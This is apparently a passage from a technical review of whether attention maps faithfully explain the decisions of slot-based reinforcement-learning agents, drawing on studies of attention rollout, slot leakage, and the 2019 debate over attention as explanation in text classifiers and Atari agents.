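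Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose two changes to the architecture. One is to shorten the keys, which did not reduce accuracy on the film reviews. The classifier was right 88.4% of the time with keys of one entry and 80.3% with the usual 64. The other is to make every head's value vectors as long as the tokens and to add the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. With value vectors of 512 entries, the weights were unique for reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that the limit was below 512 because some words in longer texts become combinations of others. In SOLD, this design would give each head value vectors of 256 entries, enough for unique weights over 133 tokens if the tokens are independent. It would not help with the first problem, since a slot can have a unique weight of 0.7 and still hardly affect the output.

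### Mixing across layers

The examples so far have had a single layer. In an actor with several layers, the earlier ones mix information between slots, so a last-layer weight shown at the green cube's position may partly reflect information about other objects.

Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT. They used gradients to estimate how sensitive each token's state was to each input word, and expressed the result as shares that add up to 100%. After the first layer, a token's own word had a median share of 30.6%. The median fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, 30% of tokens depended more on some other word than on their own.

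However, the same experiments also provide evidence that it is usually reasonable to treat a token as still standing for its word. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal division would give each word about 1.7%, and a share of 10.7% is about six times that. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map that recovered the original word from a token's final state for 93% of tokens.

The token for one object can also carry information about other objects, which the next layer may use. In SOLD's odd-one-out tasks, the target's token could store the result of comparing the target with the other objects. The output token could then attend only to the target's token, even though repainting the other objects would change which object is the target.

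BERT's figures do not transfer directly to slots. An agent has far fewer objects in view than a text has words, and its actor has a different number of layers (four in SOLD and ten in STICA). Neither Mosbach and colleagues nor Nishimoto and Matsubara report how much information mixes between their slots. Nishimoto and Matsubara average the attention weights over the layers to make their maps, which treats a slot's token in the tenth layer as if it still held information about only its own object.

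### What attention rollout corrects and ignores

SOLD's maps use attention rollout, a method from Abnar and Zuidema that accounts for this mixing by tracing the weights back through the layers to the original slots.

Rollout relies on a strong assumption, which the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes as input tokens combining linearly through the layers according to their attention weights. This would be exact only if every value vector were a copy of its token. Because of this assumption, rollout with a single layer keeps the order of the weights in the three-slot example and ranks the block first.

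Rollout also ignores the feed-forward layers, small networks that process each token after attention and can block some contributions while letting others through. Suppose the next layer of the three-slot actor passes on only the amount by which the output exceeds 0.1. The original output of 0.07 then becomes 0. Removing the block or the gripper still gives 0. Only removing the ball, the slot with the smallest weight, affects the action, because it raises the output to 0.30 and the layer passes on 0.20.

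Third, attention weights omit the sign of a contribution. Suppose that information about the marker reaches the output token by two routes, each with a rollout weight of 0.3, and that the second route reverses the direction of that information. The two contributions cancel, so the marker has no effect, but rollout adds the weights and gives a total of 0.6.

Rollout also does not depend on which output one wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, in an image classifier, rollout gives the same map regardless of which class scores highest. SOLD's actor computes a mean and a spread for each of four commands, and rollout produces one map for all eight numbers. If the arm's sideways movement depended on the marker and the arm's height depended on the table, the map could not show the difference.

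*AtMan* (2023) makes the same criticism. It also adapted rollout to models that generate text and scored the resulting explanations on a set of photographs. Rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6, against 65.5 for the paper's own method, which suppresses attention to parts of the input and measures how the output changes. The comparison is not entirely fair to rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema designed for a different kind of model, and new methods tend to do well in the papers that introduce them. It is still relevant to SOLD, whose actor is causal like the models in the comparison. Rollout's maps had large artifacts at the last two image patches, and *AtMan* suggests the causal mask as a possible reason.

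*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing* nevertheless chose rollout for its experiments, arguing that it stays closer to the network's own routing than gradient-based methods do, because the attention matrices are part of the computation that produces the answer. That is a fair description of what rollout measures, but rollout does not show how much information flows along each route.

### Slots that change the weights of others

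All the measures so far are based on what a slot contributes to a sum. A slot can also change how much the other slots contribute, because a high score for one slot lowers the weights of the rest.

Let the block, the gripper and the ball again have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but now give them values of 0, 1 and 1. The output is 0.3. The block contributes nothing to this sum, so the measure of Kobayashi and colleagues would give it zero. But if the block is removed, the other two weights grow to 0.67 and 0.33 and the output rises to 1. The block restrains the arm by taking most of the weight, so the raw weight is the better guide to its importance in this case. An attention sink can therefore affect the output, although the separator in BERT may not, since changing its weight did not change the predictions.

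With several layers, a slot can also influence where the output token attends next. Suppose the color of a lamp determines which of two blocks the arm should take. In the first layer, the output token gives the lamp a weight of 0.1 and each block 0.45, while the blocks attend only to themselves. Information from the lamp changes the output token's query for the second layer. There, the output token gives 0.9 to the left block and 0.1 to the right one if the lamp is green, and the reverse if it is red.

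For the green lamp, rollout assigns 75% of the brightness to the left block, 22% to the right block and 3% to the lamp. An engineer would conclude from this map that the arm reaches for the left block because of the left block itself. In fact the lamp determines which block the arm reaches for, but most of its effect passes through the query, which rollout does not measure. The earlier point about dim objects also needs qualifying, because a small weight limits what a slot contributes to one head's sum but not what later layers do with that contribution.

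A slot can act through the keys in much the same way. If the odd-one-out target stores the fact that its colour is different, this can change its key and attract the output token's attention in the next layer. The other objects helped produce the large weight, but the attention map shows it only on the target.

Gradients cover more of these routes than attention weights do. A gradient taken through the whole actor includes the value vectors, the feed-forward layers, and the queries and keys, and can be computed separately for each command. *GMAR* (2025) combines the two approaches by using gradients to decide how much each head counts in the rollout. This addresses the averaging over heads and ties the map to a particular output. But the method still multiplies attention matrices, so it still treats a large weight within a head as a large contribution. Other methods combine attention gradients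 with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output score back through the network one layer at a time.

Gradients describe only the effects of very small changes. If the lamp is clearly green, making it slightly less green may barely affect the query, so the lamp's gradient will be close to zero even though turning it red would send the arm to the other block. To detect this dependence, someone has to change the lamp's color and run the actor again.

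Theory can therefore show that attention weights may mislead, but not how often they do. That depends on the value vectors, queries and later layers that training produces. The values in the three-slot example were chosen for illustration, and a trained actor might never produce similar ones. The count of 100 free changes would be the same for an actor of SOLD's size with random parameters. Anyone with a trained actor could compare the lengths of its value vectors across slots in a single pass through the network, but neither Mosbach and colleagues nor Nishimoto and Matsubara report doing so.

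## Measuring whether a slot contains only its own object

Even if an actor's readout weights matched each slot's influence exactly, they would measure the influence of slots, not objects. When SOLD's map highlights the green cube, the weight belongs to a slot whose mask covers the cube. If that slot also holds information about the red marker, or if a neighbouring slot holds some of the information about the cube, a viewer would be wrong to read the slot's weight as the cube's influence.

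### Editing one object at a time

One way to check the label is to change a single object and measure which slots change. *EditCLEVR* (Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish, 2026) presents a benchmark built on this idea, with 20,000 pairs of synthetic images in the style of CLEVR, a widely used set of rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders. Each scene contains three to six objects, and both images in a pair share a layout. In most pairs, exactly one object differs in colour, material, size or shape. In 2,000 control pairs, only the renderer's random seed differs.

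For each object $j$, the benchmark compares its vector before and after the edit, $z_j$ and $z'_j$, both scaled to length one:

$$d_j=\lVert z_j-z'_j\rVert,\qquad \text{share}=\frac{d_{j^\star}}{\sum_j d_j}$$

Here $j^\star$ is the edited object. If its vector moves by 0.6 and the vectors of three other objects move by 0.2 each, its share of the total movement is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. The share would be 1 if each slot held only its own object and there were no rendering noise.

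Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the four attributes from an object's vector. A pair passes their relaxed test if the probes predict the new value correctly and their predictions for every other attribute of every object stay the same. The strict test also requires the probes to predict every attribute in the second image correctly.

They tested two models that find objects on their own. The first, Slot Attention with a convolutional encoder, is the more similar of the two to the encoder in SOLD. The second, DINOSAUR, applies Slot Attention to features from DINO, a pretrained vision transformer. For comparison, they averaged DINO's features within each object's true outline, and also within DINOSAUR's masks. The table gives results for 3,000 pairs with familiar combinations of colour and shape, except for the last column, which gives results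 for the control pairs.

| Source of the object vectors | Edited object moved most | Its share of the movement | Relaxed test passed | Strict test passed | Average movement without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 57.3% | 43.7% | 12.5% | 1.1% | 0.073 |
| DINOSAUR | 79.9% | 37.4% | 69.4% | 64.0% | 0.116 |
| DINO features, true outlines | 90.5% | 38.6% | 85.6% | 81.7% | 0.240 |
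| DINO features, DINOSAUR's masks | 33.1% | 23.6% | 21.0% | 11.2% | 0.070 |

If every object's vector moved equally, the edited object's vector would account for an average of about 24% of the movement. Its share is higher with Slot Attention, but more than half of the movement is in the vectors of unedited objects.

Some of this movement may be noise rather than leakage between slots. With true outlines, DINO's vectors moved by 0.24 on average even when nothing in the scene had changed. Suppose three unedited objects each move by this amount and the edited object moves by 0.45. The edited object's share is then 0.45/1.17 = 38%, almost exactly the measured value, although no information has leaked. A better measure of leakage would subtract the noise:

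$$\text{leakage}=\mathbb{E}[d_j\mid\text{another object edited}]-\mathbb{E}[d_j\mid\text{nothing edited}]$$

EditCLEVR contains the pairs needed to compute this, but Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish do not report it. They also define a measure of whether the probes' readings of unedited objects stay the same, but give no separate results for it.

Slot Attention's low pass rates are similarly ambiguous. A more powerful probe with two hidden layers read the edited attribute correctly in 90.3% of pairs, but only 36.3% passed the relaxed test. A scene with six objects has 23 attributes that should stay the same, and a pair fails if the reading of any one of them changes. If noise had a 3% chance of changing each reading, about half of these pairs would fail even without leakage. This may partly explain why Slot Attention's pass rate with the simple probe fell from 22.9% for three objects to 2.2%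 for six, in results pooled over several test sets.

The benchmark also includes a test in which cubes and cylinders swap the colours they had in training. On the 327 pairs most affected by the swap, DINOSAUR's pass rate on the relaxed test fell from 69.4% to 13.7%. With true outlines it fell from 85.6% to 31.0%, so poor object discovery cannot be the whole cause. The edited object's vector still changed most in 89.8% of the pairs with true outlines. This suggests the change usually stayed in the right vector but the probes decoded it incorrectly. An actor trained on one set of objects could make the same kind of error with its slots when the objects change.

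None of the tested models comes from an agent, and SOLD's encoder also draws on earlier frames, so these numbers do not transfer directly. EditCLEVR also has no edits that move an object, although position is the most important information for controlling a robot arm. SOLD's tasks run in a simulator, so its developers could easily shift one distractor by a few centimetres, encode the image again and measure how much the cube's slot changes compared with a control pair.

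### One object in several slots

Mosbach and colleagues found that the number of slots SOLD uses for the robot varies. It uses one slot for the whole arm in one pushing scene, two for the robot in a button-pressing example, and three in a hammering example. They regard the split as a meaningful division into parts, such as the jaws of the gripper. Dividing the robot this way is reasonable, but it changes how the attention map looks.

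Suppose the encoder splits a robot across three slots with a readout weight of 0.2 each, while the cube's slot has 0.3 and a distractor's has 0.1. The robot receives 0.6 in total, twice as much as the cube. But the map colours each region by the weight of its own slot, so the cube is brighter than any part of the robot. If the robot were in one slot with a weight of 0.6, it would be twice as bright as the cube. Adding up the weights of slots that share an object would correct this, but someone would first have to decide which slots those are.

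*Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2026) uses the term "representation fragmentation" for the spread of one object over several slots. In its experiments, eight slot-based models each encoded photographs as seven slots, and language models used the slots to answer questions about the photographs. An existing score, grounded accuracy, gives credit for a correct answer according to how well the slots' masks overlap the relevant objects, regardless of which slots the language model used. With Phi-2 as the language model, the eight slot-based models scored between 30.8% and 39.2%.

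Singh and colleagues then used gradients to find the slots each answer was most sensitive to. For a question about two objects, they kept the top two slots and measured overlap for only those slots' masks. The scores fell to between 11.5% and 13.9%, so the slots that most influenced the answer, as far as gradients can identify them, often did not cover the relevant objects well.

Fragmentation is only one possible cause of this drop. If two slots each cover half of an object and the method keeps only one, the overlap cannot exceed 50%, even if the language model used both halves properly. The score also falls when the model relies on an unrelated slot, or when gradients rank the slots wrongly. A second gradient method gave scores of only 7.6% to 9.5% for six of the encoders, though it ranked the encoders in a similar order. The comparison suggests that the step from slot to object often fails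 in photographs, but it is weaker evidence of how often objects are split.

Two objects can also share one slot. Mosbach and colleagues tested a version of SOLD whose encoder stopped learning after pretraining on random movements, in which the arm rarely lifted a block. When the arm lifted a blue block, this encoder merged the block with blue parts of the arm, and the decoded image showed the arm running between the gripper's fingers. SOLD normally keeps training the encoder during the task, which fixed the reconstruction. Without this training, a bright region on the lifted block could have reflected attention to the arm.

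### Good performance with poor slots

If a successful agent needed well-separated slots, its success would be indirect evidence that the labels on its map are right. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) studied how slot separation relates to success in agents that plan with a slot-based world model. Their first task was PushT, where a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. They trained world models on encoders saved at different stages of training and kept the rest of the agent the same. Success rose with two standard measures of how well the slots separate objects (correlations of 0.96 and 0.94). However, the later encoders may also have improved in other ways that helped.

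An older encoder, VideoSAUR, visibly spread objects over several slots and mixed them with the background. An agent using it succeeded 74.7% of the time, against 84.7% with a newer encoder that produced clean slots. When Nazirjonov and colleagues also gave the VideoSAUR agent the measured state of its own body and trained the world model to fill in hidden slots, its success rate rose to 85.3%. An agent can therefore do as well with badly mixed slots as with clean ones, so SOLD's success rates do not show that its slots are clean.

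Slot-quality scores can also miss the object that matters. In Nazirjonov and colleagues' second task, a robot arm moves a small cube. The arm is large and easy to segment, so it dominates the scores, while the cube contributes little. SOLD's red marker is also small, so a score averaged over the whole scene would depend little on its slot.

### Masks and encoder attention

Researchers draw the map by painting each slot's weight onto its decoder mask. Even with one slot per object, this mask doesn't record where the slot got its information. The encoder's attention selects the image features that enter the slot, and the decoder then computes the mask from the finished slot. Only the training objective of reconstructing the image links the mask to the encoder's attention.

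The green cube's slot could pick up information about the red marker through convolutional features at the cube's edge, which also depend on nearby pixels that may belong to the marker. It could also pick up this information through the small transformer that SAVi's slots use to exchange information between frames. The cube's mask can still look clean, because the decoder can reconstruct the marker's pixels from the marker's own slot. The reconstruction loss does little to make the encoder remove the extra information, since that information doesn't make the reconstructed image worse.

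EditCLEVR also shows that a slot's contents can be much more specific to its object than its mask is. DINOSAUR's masks almost always included the right object, but the overlap between mask and object was only 9.8% of the area they covered together. If an object lies almost entirely inside its mask, the mask is therefore about ten times as large as the object. When Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish averaged DINO's features over these masks, only 21.0% of pairs passed the relaxed test, compared with 69.4% for DINOSAUR's own slots. The more powerful probe narrowed the gap, to 55.5% for the averaged features and 77.3% for the slots. A map drawn with such masks would highlight a large area around each object, even if the slot held mostly the object itself.

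An easy check would be to draw the same readout weights on the encoder's attention as well. If the two pictures differed, a viewer would know not to trust the outlines. A match would be weaker evidence that the outlines are right, because encoder attention also doesn't show what a slot carries over from earlier frames or what information each feature includes from its surroundings.

### When the background slot carries the target

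STICA represents the static background with a separate learned vector, which the policy and value networks do not receive. The vector is the same at every time step, so it cannot record a target's current position. Nishimoto and Matsubara also trained a version without this vector, and one of its ordinary slots came to represent the background and the agent's body. Images decoded from that slot show faint traces of other objects, and the object slots contain faint traces of the background.

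The policy and value networks of this version attended broadly across the scene, including the background. Nishimoto and Matsubara suggest that the networks accidentally use the object information there and make poor decisions because it is incomplete. This is plausible, but they did not erase this information to see whether the actions changed. The background slot might also be an attention sink.

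Suppose their explanation is right and an agent has to steer towards a green button. Its single attention head gives a weight of 0.2 to the button's slot, 0.1 to an obstacle's slot and 0.7 to the background slot. The button and obstacle slots have a value of 0. The background slot's value depends on its trace of the button, and is +1 if the button is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. When the button is on the right, the output is 0.7 and the agent turns right.

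The weights are a good guide to how this network uses its slots. Removing the background slot would make the output 0, while removing the button's slot and rescaling the other weights would make it 0.875. Yet the map would mislead almost anyone. A pixel on the floor has a brightness of 0.7. If the button's mask is 0.95 at the button and the background's is 0.05, a pixel on the button has a brightness of 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.225. The button looks nearly irrelevant, although its position alone determines which way the agent turns. An engineer might retrain the agent to ignore the floor, when the fault is that the encoder has put the button's position in the background slot.

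Moving the button and encoding the image again would reveal the fault, because the background slot would change along with the button's slot. But this test involves only the encoder, so it would give the same result for a different actor that read the same slots but computed a value of 0 for the background slot regardless of the button's position. For that actor, the button's trace in the background slot would not affect the action through this head, even with a weight of 0.7. Tests of slot contents can therefore show whether "background" is the right label for that weight, but not whether the actor uses what the slot contains.

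## Controlled tests of attention in text classifiers and game-playing agents

An actor that relies on the background slot and an actor that does not use it can produce the same attention map. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the attention weights or the scene and observe how the network responds. The experiments that shaped the dispute about attention date from 2019 and used text classifiers and agents that play Atari games. None of these models divided an image into slots, so the numerical results do not apply directly to SOLD or STICA, but most of the tests could be applied to them.

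### Searching for different weights with the same output

In the text classifiers, a recurrent network, usually an LSTM, reads the text in both directions while keeping a running memory, and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight, and an output layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction. Researchers then shade each word by its weight, much as SOLD's developers shade objects.

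Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention maps on film reviews, news, tweets, hospital discharge summaries and other texts. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance, the gradient and the leave-one-out effect (the change in the prediction after deleting the word). They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. On full-length film reviews, τ between weights and gradients averaged 0.37, which means they ranked a little over two thirds of the pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. Across all the datasets, average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out effects.

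Noise could explain some of this disagreement, since most words in a long text hardly matter and their ranking is close to arbitrary. But the same noise affects gradients and leave-one-out effects, and these agreed with each other better than with the attention weights, by more than 0.2 on average. Agreement also rose when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes every word separately. On the film reviews, τ with gradients rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM causes the low agreement, because each vector it produces can depend on every word in the text, while the attention map shows that vector's weight on only one word.

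Their best-known experiment asked whether other weights would have changed the prediction. They left the rest of the trained network alone and searched for new weights $\tilde\alpha$ as far as possible from the original weights $\alpha$:

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_c\lvert \tilde y_c-y_c\rvert\le\varepsilon$$

Here $y_c$ and $\tilde y_c$ are the predicted probabilities of class $c$ under the old and new weights. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the value used for classification, the probability in a two-class task may change by at most one percentage point. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the old and new weights are identical and reaches 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. If two words have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping those weights gives a JSD of 0.37.

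For many texts the search came close to the maximum. In one hostile film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the classifier put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. The alternative weights emphasised "was", and the probability was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Even randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the probability by only 0.006.

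Patients with diabetes were an exception. A few words in their discharge summaries indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention weight off those words did change the output. Robot scenes may be closer to this case, since a scene usually contains only one goal marker, whereas a hostile review contains many hostile words.

### Zeroing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test. They ignored the words and checked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that the attention layer reads. They removed a vector by setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others, as in the example with the block, the gripper and the ball. Their classifiers sorted reviews and Yahoo Answers questions into five or ten classes. The main model first condensed each sentence into a vector, so its last attention layer usually had ten or fewer sentences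 to weigh, about as many as SOLD has slots per frame.

The largest attention weight did carry information. In 8.7% of cases on the Yahoo questions, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the decision but removing a random other sentence did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith think redundancy explains part of this, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

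They then removed vectors in ranked order until the decision changed, which should take few removals if the ranking is good. Ranking by gradient usually took fewer removals than ranking by attention weight. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. The comparison shows that there were often smaller decisive sets than the ones found by attention weight, though Serrano and Smith do not treat gradients as the true measure of importance.

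A less noticed result in their appendix favours attention. In 14 of 24 models, removing only the vector ranked highest by attention changed the decision more often than removing only the one ranked highest by the gradient. The item with the highest attention weight may therefore be more trustworthy than the order of the items below it.

Serrano and Smith also found that the encoder mattered. With recurrent encoders, they often had to remove a large share of the vectors before the decision changed. They had to remove fewer when each word's vector could draw only on its near neighbours, and fewer still when there was no encoder. Without an encoder, the attention weights also ranked the vectors about as well as gradients or better. Two independent studies thus traced much of the problem to how information is mixed before the attention layer, not to the weights themselves.

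### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed what the alternative weights show. One of their objections is that the attention layer computes its weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed these parameters and chose new weights for each text separately, so no actual model produces their alternatives. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

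The other objection is logical. An explanation can be useful without being the only one possible, or, as Wiegreffe and Pinter put it, "existence does not entail exclusivity". A film review has 179 words on average, and the classifier combines their vectors into one number, so many combinations of weights will give the same result. The trained model still used one particular combination. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that whether alternative weights undermine an explanation depends on its purpose. If readers want only a plausible rationale, a second rationale does not refute the first. If readers want a faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that very different weights for the same prediction would be a problem, provided that a coherent model can produce them.

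They proposed four tests. The simplest is to train the classifier with equal weights on all words. If this version does as well as the original, attention was not needed, and they argued that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They scored models by F1, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934 on two sets of news texts. They dropped the news texts as unsuitable for the debate, although Jain and Wallace had counted them as evidence.

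Another test trained the same classifier eight times from different random starting points to see how much attention varies when nobody tries to change it. The weights were surprisingly stable on single sentences from film reviews. They varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less striking. But if several equally good classifiers highlight different words for the same patient, a doctor who sees one attention map should not take it as a description of the patient's record.

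For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter copied the weights into a simpler model that processes each word separately, and kept them frozen while they trained that model. They reasoned that weights which help a model without any access to context must capture something real about which words matter. The fourth test trained an adversary, a complete classifier whose training loss rewards it for matching the original's predictions while attending elsewhere:

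$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\sum_c\lvert y^{a}_c-y^{b}_c\rvert-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha^{a}\,\Vert\,\alpha^{b})$$

The superscripts stand for the adversary and the base model, and KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the adversary's attention further from the base model's. The objection to choosing weights separately for each text does not apply here, because the adversary uses one set of parameters to compute the weights for every text. The table shows how well the simpler model did with each set of frozen weights.

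| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Copied from the original LSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Copied from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself. On both kinds of film review, it did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something meaningful that an adversary cannot easily reproduce. Anaemia is the exception, which they attribute to skewed data and a few words that strongly predict the label.

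Yet the adversaries themselves classified well. On full film reviews, the adversary in the table had an F1 of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original, even though their attention weights differed by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they find that it is less easy than the earlier search suggested.

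The weights work well for the adversary but not for the simpler model, probably because the LSTM had carried the review's sentiment into the vectors of neutral words. An adversary that attends to "was" can get the sentiment from that word's vector, but the simpler model gets only the word itself. If so, the adversary's weights could be faithful to its own computation, and the mistake would be to label them with words. The same problem arises with the background slot that holds the button's position. This problem also limits the frozen-weight test, which shows that the original weights fall on words that are informative about the right answer. A classifier's weights could do that even if the classifier drew its answer from something else.

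### The dispute since then

Models can also be trained to give little attention to inputs they still use, so a developer could hide a model's reliance on an input from anyone who checks only its attention map.

Much of the later work tried to improve attention as an explanation rather than evaluate it. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists guided training, sparse weights and additional training objectives for individual words among the proposals. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other measures of importance already exist. An agent's developer may use attention for convenience, since the agent already computes the weights for every decision.

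In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied tasks in which only a small, unknown part of the input determines the answer. They showed that ordinary training can produce accurate models whose attention does not identify that part, and that training methods that encourage sparse weights help. SOLD's pushing task is roughly of this kind, so good performance on it does not prove that the attention weights select the relevant part of the input.

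*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still described both original positions as based mainly on experiments, and reported the view that the answer depends heavily on the language task. The theory is also unsettled. Naim and Asher argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong, although their own proof has the flaw noted earlier. Researchers also still study recurrent models, for example in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025).

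*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention maps as correlational evidence that is useful for generating hypotheses, and requires interventions such as ablation, which disables part of a network, before any causal claim. Both sides of the 2019 debate could probably accept this position. The 2019 papers' results disagree less than their titles suggest. In all three studies, attention weights carried some information about importance, but none gives a reason to trust a single map without testing it.

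### An agent that sees only through attention

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built attention into the agent as a bottleneck. The agent's vision network turns each Atari frame into a 27 by 20 grid of locations. Four queries, computed from the agent's memory of earlier steps, each produce a set of weights over this grid. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives information about the current frame only through the four resulting weighted sums. SOLD's output token is similarly restricted, except that it collects information from slots in several layers.

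To check that attention influences the action, Mott and colleagues pasted an extra fish into the frames of Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where fish never appeared in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This is a single illustrated case, but it is the right kind of test because the researchers changed one object and both the attention map and the behaviour changed in response.

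Mott and colleagues also tested whether the dark regions of the maps matter. In four games, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero, rescaled the rest and let the agent play 15 times. It scored 88 ± 11% of its normal result in Breakout, 89 ± 13% in Ms. Pacman, 98 ± 12% in Space Invaders and 116 ± 29% in Seaquest. They conclude that performance does not suffer, though the margin in Breakout is wide enough to include a loss of about a fifth. The result supports ignoring the dark regions, but it does not show that every bright region matters. Testing that would require suppressing the large weights instead.

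In a third comparison, similar to the test with equal weights, Mott and colleagues trained agents whose queries were fixed instead of depending on memory. The original design scored higher in five of seven games and about the same in Enduro, a racing game. In Seaquest, the agent with fixed queries scored 1,436% of the human level, compared with 28% for the original. Mott and colleagues suggest that enemies in Seaquest follow such a regular pattern that the agent has little need for sequential decisions. Whether attention needs to be selective evidently depends on the game, so the answer for one of SOLD's tasks may not hold for another.

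Finally, Mott and colleagues blurred the image at one point at a time and measured how much the agent's action probabilities and value estimate changed. In their example from Ms. Pacman, the sensitive areas matched the attention, and one head mainly affected the action while another affected the value estimate. The agreement is encouraging, though the evidence for it consists of pictures. They also caution that the attention maps may not fully explain a decision.

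### Turning stories about saliency into experiments

It is easy to read a story about an agent's behaviour into maps of this kind. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims from 11 papers that interpreted agents using saliency maps, which are heat maps of how important each part of the input is. Forty of the claims explained the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Nine of the 46 relied on attention maps, and none of those nine was counted as tested. That count is strict, since Mott and colleagues had experimented with inserting fish, but most of their interpretations, such as "trip-wires" that alert the agent to an approaching bullet, rested on watching the maps.

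Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such claims in three parts, namely that a concept is salient, that the agent has therefore learned a certain representation, and that this representation results in a certain behaviour. They then edited the game itself, using a version of Atari in which researchers can move objects at will, so that every image was still one the game could produce. Their agents used ordinary convolutional networks without attention, and the team drew three kinds of saliency map, based on gradients, blurring and masking whole objects.

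Breakout players often dig a tunnel through the bricks and send the ball behind them. Saliency maps often highlight this tunnel, and researchers have concluded that the agent aims at it. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the pattern. The saliency therefore depended partly on the tunnel's location.

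In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues reset the score from time to time, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down, and followed 50 games for 1,000 steps under each edit. All four edits reduced the reward, by different amounts, while the saliency of the score stayed much the same. With object masking, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour. They do not stress that the saliency maps correctly identified the score as something the agent depended on. The agent played worse when the score changed, even though the score has no role in how the game unfolds. The maps did not show how the agent depended on it.

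The last case tested the impression that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach. Over 1,000 frames, the blurring method gave correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies, so nearer enemies were slightly more salient. When the researchers moved the enemies directly, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, with no consistent sign. Some other feature of the game had presumably changed along with distance. Watching recorded games is not enough to separate the effect of that feature from the effect of distance.

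Only the score experiment measured how well the agent played. The other two checked whether saliency moved as expected under the proposed explanation, which tests how the saliency map was interpreted more than what caused the agent's actions.

Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, linked a relevance map to a choice more directly. They trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong, with one ball, with a second ball that earned nothing, or with a second ball that also earned points. They then created 100 situations in which two balls arrived at the same moment, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The share of relevance on each ball matched the agents' preference between the balls. Agents trained with the ball that earned nothing still had some relevance on it and sometimes hit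 it. Part of the match follows from the design, because the version of the game shapes both relevance and preference. The study measured "attention" as layer-wise relevance, traced back through a convolutional network, rather than as attention weights. The forced choice would suit a slot-based agent well, since each ball would ideally have its own slot.

### From words and pixels to slots

The effect of mixing information between inputs is the text-classifier finding that carries over most clearly. SOLD's slots exchange information before the output token reads them, so it resembles the classifiers with a recurrent encoder more than those without one. The most favourable results for attention came from models where nothing mixed before the weights applied. An actor that read unmixed slots through a single attention layer would be closer to that case, though it might struggle with tasks that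 require comparing objects.

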